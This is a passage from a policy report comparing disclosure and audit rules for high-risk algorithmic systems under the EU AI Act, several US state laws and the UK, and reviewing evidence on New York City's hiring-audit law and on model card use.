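| Intended use and uses ruled out | The intended purpose, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or rights | Small |
| Quantitative analyses by group | The expected level of accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups | The Act does not mention combinations of groups |
| Training and evaluation data | "When appropriate", relevant information about the datasets | A model card always has this heading |

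How much makers must disclose depends largely on how regulators read the words "when appropriate". The maker of the imaginary Sorter 2.1 could report that it misses 34% of qualified women and 35% of qualified people aged 40 or over, but leave out that it misses 45% of qualified women aged 40 or over, arguing that the Act does not require figures for combined groups. But the Act goes further than a model card in some ways. The instructions must explain how people should oversee the system and how often it needs updates. They must also be correct, so misleading instructions would break the law.

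### Police systems in the register

The public will not see the entries for police systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, developers and police forces register these systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The entries are shorter too. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires developers of other high-risk systems to upload their instructions for use, but exempts developers of systems for law enforcement, migration or border control. Police forces also leave out the summary of their rights assessment, which a state school would have to publish.

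So the Act will require the least public disclosure about policing, the sector with the strongest evidence of harm. Police have a fair reason to hide details that would help a suspect avoid detection, but a product's name and its error rates for each group would hardly do that. The Home Office published both for Cognitec and Idemia without revealing anything about an investigation.

The Act does limit police face searches in other ways. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police to get permission from a judge or a similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search recorded footage for a suspect or a convicted person. They do not need permission to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, which is the kind of search that led police to Dillon and Williams. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally "solely" on the result.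 A photo line-up might be enough to satisfy that rule, so the rule has the same weakness as the lead-only policies in American departments.

Police must also record each search in the case file and send annual reports on their use of the software to the market regulator and the data protection authority. The Act lets them combine several uses in one report and withhold sensitive operational data. If the reports are still detailed enough, European regulators should know more than American researchers do about how much police use the software.

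### What the digital omnibus changed

The duties on high-risk systems in these three sectors were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus", postponed them to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The bans kept their 2025 start date.

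The omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty. But the duty applies to high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the article that defines them, so companies probably have little to register before December 2027.

If a developer put a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The omnibus extends this exemption to every later copy of the same model. A company could therefore sell a résumé ranker to new customers in 2029 without documenting it, as long as the first sale was before December 2027 and the design stayed the same. Most vendors update their software often, so the exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities, including police forces and state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

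The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because of late technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce them. Starting on time would have raised costs. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, will also be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

The Act lets developers classify a product on the list as not high-risk in some cases where it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as most résumé rankers probably do. Developers that use this exemption must still register the product and keep a written assessment that authorities can request. The omnibus also removed two items from the public entry, including the summary of the developer's reasons, so outsiders will be able to see which exemption a company has claimed but not why it thinks it qualifies.

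The omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. European privacy law strictly limits the use of data on race, health and other sensitive traits, but the Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Deployers and the makers of other AI systems may now do so too, although nothing obliges them to. They may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules protect the people in the data, but a court or researcher who later doubts the result would have to rely on the company's account of its own test.

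### Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad AI law of any American state, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies take steps to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty. Its remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says the law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs and education. The law does not list policing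 among these areas.

The information goes mainly to the people the software assesses. Someone turned down for a job can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, ask for a person to reconsider the decision. These rights resemble those the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis already had. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers that use these tools for hiring, promotion, pay or performance reviews to prepare notices, records and a review process.

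The privacy group EPIC is more critical of the law. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that many of the organisations likely to use such tools are exempt, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. An applicant who never gets the required notice cannot sue over the omission, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### Hiring rules in Illinois and California

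Since January 2026, Illinois's civil rights law has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has barred them from using it in ways that have a discriminatory effect. An older Illinois law requires employers who use AI to analyze video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what it evaluates, and to get the applicant's consent. Employers who rely on the AI alone to choose whom to meet in person must also report to a state agency the race and ethnicity of the people it passes and rejects. Neither law requires employers to tell applicants how often the software is wrong.

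California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from automated hiring tools for four years. People outside the company see the data only if there is a complaint or lawsuit. In those cases, evidence that the employer tested for bias can count in its favor, and evidence that it didn't can count against it. A rule like this would help with part of Mobley's problem by preserving the scores, but it would not create a record of applicants' ages if the employer never asked for them.

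The state's privacy regulator has separately adopted rules, due to apply from January 2027, that require larger businesses to tell people before a machine makes an important decision about them and to explain the result if asked. The rules apply only when software completely or almost completely replaces human judgement. An employer whose recruiters review the software's ranking may therefore not be covered, even if the recruiters mostly follow it, as people did in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. Colorado's wording fits that evidence better because it covers software that materially influences a decision.

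### State limits on arrests

For American police, the most useful disclosure rules cover individual cases. Washington State's 2020 law bars police from using a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause and requires them to tell defendants before trial that they used face recognition. Agencies must also publish a report on the system, and the vendor must let outsiders test it for differences in accuracy between groups. Testing by outsiders would help the many departments that cannot run such tests themselves.

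Maryland's 2024 law requires independently obtained evidence in addition to a face recognition match, and prosecutors must tell the defence which system police used and which databases they searched. The law might not have helped Kimberlee Williams, because detectives cannot disclose a search they do not know about.

### The UK's transparency record

Britain has no general law on AI documentation. Its main disclosure rule is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy has made the standard compulsory for central departments since 2024, and it also covers many national public bodies. An organisation fills in a standard form and the government publishes it online. The form starts with a short description in plain language, then gives more detail on the data, the human review and the risks.

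The records are public, so journalists and people affected can read them without making a request. The standard does not bind local police forces, schools or private employers, but it does cover central departments, including the Home Office, which bought the new software for the national face search. Departments can withhold information on grounds such as preventing crime, so a record might omit the threshold that police use.

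### Cost, secrecy and conflicting rules

Companies' most common complaint is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed the requirements but changed little of substance. The burden is real, but it depends heavily on a company's size. Suppose a proper test of a hiring tool costs $1 million a year. Spread over the 356 million applications that employers received through Workday's software in 2024, that is about 0.3 cents each. For a start-up that handles 10,000 applications, it is $100 each. This is a good reason to give small firms simpler forms and shared test data, but not to exempt large vendors.

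Trade secrecy is a limited objection to disclosure, because most of these laws require information about how well a system works, not its formula. The National Physical Laboratory published detailed error rates for two commercial products without releasing any source code. Where a law does require technical detail, as the EU's does, the detail goes to regulators, who can pass it to public bodies that enforce discrimination law. Those bodies could use it without making it public. But people like Loomis and the Houston teachers would still be unable to check their own scores.

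In the United States the main complaint is that each state has its own rules. A company hiring nationally may have to give different notices in Illinois and Colorado, and publish audit results in New York City. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists this among the pressures that led Colorado to narrow its law. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which EPIC says 40 attorneys general opposed.

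A single national rule would be easier for companies and could be better for applicants, too. But banning state rules without passing a federal disclosure law would help companies and leave applicants with less information. The state laws also conflict less than the complaint suggests. They mostly require different notices and records, and an employer can usually comply with all of them at once. The main expense is testing a product for errors by group, which a vendor needs to do only once per version, however many states require the results.

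## Studies of whether disclosure happens and what it changes

New York City has the longest-running law requiring disclosure about hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Researchers and state auditors have since checked how many employers publish these audits, what the audits contain and how well the city enforces the law. There is much less evidence on whether audits, datasheets or model cards change decisions.

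### What New York requires

In New York City, an employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must publish the results on its website, along with the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell applicants who live in the city what the software assesses. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

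The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means the employer relies on the software's result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers using the same program can therefore have different duties. In *New Research*, the consumer group Consumer Reports objects that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The audits leave out age and disability, so they would not have helped with Mobley's age claim against Workday.

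The rule includes a worked example of an audit for a résumé screener. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
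| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The auditor compares each racial group with white applicants and each combined group with white men, because those had the highest selection rates.

Native American women are the only group in the example with a ratio below the four-fifths line of 0.8. But an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. The exception is sound because selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

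When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This method can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cut-off is 0.25.

The law sets no minimum ratio. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department told employers that they do not have to take any specific action after an audit with poor results, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

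### How many employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

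A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law's definition does not cover its software. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the audit somewhere the students did not find, or may be hiding a bad result. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be 5% if all 267 used software that the law covers, and 70% if only 20 did. Nobody outside the companies knows how many use such software, so outsiders cannot calculate how many are breaking the law.

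The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little information about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

Even employers that complied made the documents hard to find. The students had usually clicked through more than a dozen pages before giving up on finding an audit, and only 31% of the documents they identified as possible audits were audits. None of the audits explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

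### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier record. For 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the software.

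In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The Cornell study had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but that is a share of ratios, not of audits. An audit like the city's example reports 23 ratios, some for very small groups, so it can easily contain one below 0.8 even if nearly all the others are higher. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

The published results probably make the software look fairer than it is. In a companion to the Cornell study, auditors said that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the software. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, since the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

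Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

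In the city's example, 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the software rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, or 26.6%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.27. Both extremes are unlikely, but even if only 38 of the 250 were Black, in line with the known applicants, the ratio could be as low as 0.77. For women, the lowest possible ratio is 0.81, so the missing data could not bring it below the 0.8 threshold.

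In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. The true ratios may be much better, but an employer with many applicants whose group is unknown cannot use its audit to show that its software treats groups equally.

The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores don't reflect how the software treats anyone, so they could not have revealed bias in it.

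Even when an audit uses real records, they may come from other companies, because employers can pool their data. JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers posted audit reports on HireVue's software that appeared to contain the same results. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the audit concerned that company's own hiring.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department responsible for the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local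 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. All 32 came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review would not have caught an employer that published nothing.

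The city relies mainly on complaints, and it asks complainants for the name and type of the software. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either, which makes the most serious breaches the hardest to report. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

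Enforcement may improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has more money and staff under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission and favours tougher enforcement. That approach applies to all of the department's work, of which the hiring law is only a small part.

### Documents that nobody has to write

Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 1 October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers filled in the section on training most often. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, though an employer or police force would need the last two most.

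*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site. More than 90% described the model's structure, its computing needs and the measures used to evaluate it. About 60% listed uses that the developer ruled out, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings. Evaluation was among the best-documented subjects in this survey but among the worst in the larger one, perhaps because these 100 cards are a better-documented sample. A card can name an overall accuracy measure without reporting errors by group, so neither survey's figure for evaluation shows how often developers publish a disaggregated evaluation.

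Both surveys covered models that developers share openly. The products that police forces, recruiters and schools buy are often not shared this way, and no survey has established how many of them come with a model card.

Public registers also depend on organisations reporting their own systems. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There is no complete list of the government's algorithms to compare them with. New York City relies on its agencies to report their AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city said its latest annual report listed more tools than any before it, which could mean that agencies are reporting better or using more software.

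### Whether a document changes a decision

Karen Boyd tested datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 people a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it for a task. Eleven of them had a datasheet. Participants in both groups noticed problems, but those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often.

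This supports Gebru and colleagues' hope that a datasheet would make developers think about their data. But the study was small, and it covered only what people said in one session while a researcher watched. An engineer with a deadline may notice the same problem and use the data anyway.

Studies of model cards have mostly collected opinions. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, including analysts with no special training in machine learning, as they explored ordinary and interactive cards. Such interviews can show what readers find confusing, but not whether a card leads them to choose a better model or stop using a bad one.

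Liang and colleagues also ran a field experiment, writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Weekly downloads then tended to rise, perhaps because people understood the models better and so trusted them more. But downloads do not show whether users chose the right model for their task, and a well-written card may work partly as an advertisement.

Published test results have had a clearer effect on products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested products from the three companies named in *Gender Shades*. All three had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's fell from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of 31.4% on the same group. The companies may have been planning improvements anyway, but Amazon's result makes it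 more likely that the publicity helped. Because outsiders did the testing and named the companies, this is better evidence for independent tests than for documents that developers write about themselves.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the software altogether because of New York's law, even though the city was not enforcing it. This could help applicants if the employers dropped biased programs, or hurt them if the employers went back to recruiters who are just as biased and whose decisions nobody audits.

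Nobody has measured whether a datasheet, model card or bias audit changed whom an employer hired, whom the police arrested or what grade a pupil received. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether discrimination had risen or fallen under New York's law. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need selection rates from before and after it, both for employers that published audits and for similar ones that did not.

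Researchers may find it easier to compare how closely sentences in Wisconsin followed COMPAS scores before and after the *Loomis* ruling, which made the written cautions compulsory. Other changes in the courts would complicate the comparison, but it would measure something that matters to defendants.

### Whether disclosure takes the place of accountability

Some critics argue that publishing a document lets an organisation look responsible without changing anything. New York's law is good evidence for this, because an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. Some companies have treated an audit as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that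 used pass marks and had never published a failing result.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law does not settle how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules and reach different conclusions about the same product.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that published figures help people enforce other laws. A rejected applicant who sues for disparate impact needs selection rates, which Mobley has struggled to get from Workday. Employers would also have little reason to withhold bad results if publishing them were harmless. Publication also allowed the Comptroller and outside researchers to find the faults in the audits. This is a good argument, but it holds only if employers have to publish their bad results too. A central register would help,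 especially if employers had to file an audit there before using the software.

A second criticism is that disclosure often reaches people who cannot act on it. An applicant in New York who finds an audit and dislikes the result can ask for another selection process, but if the employer does not offer one, the applicant must accept the software or give up on the job. The audit also does not show whether the company's human recruiters would be any fairer. Disclosure can backfire too. Research on employment has found that equal opportunity statements sometimes reduce applications from minority job seekers.

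Applicants need not be the main readers of disclosures. Wright and colleagues criticised New York's law, but thought it was most likely to work by making employers measure their results and ask whether they needed the software at all. Documents can also help people who have someone to act for them. A defendant may not understand a false match rate, but a defence lawyer can use it to challenge an arrest, which is why the disclosure order in *Arteaga* could matter more than a public web page. For job applicants, the equivalent would be a regulator or a group lawsuit. New York's law does not let applicants sue over a missing audit or notice, so they still depend on a department that missed at least 16 of the 17 potential breaches in its own review.
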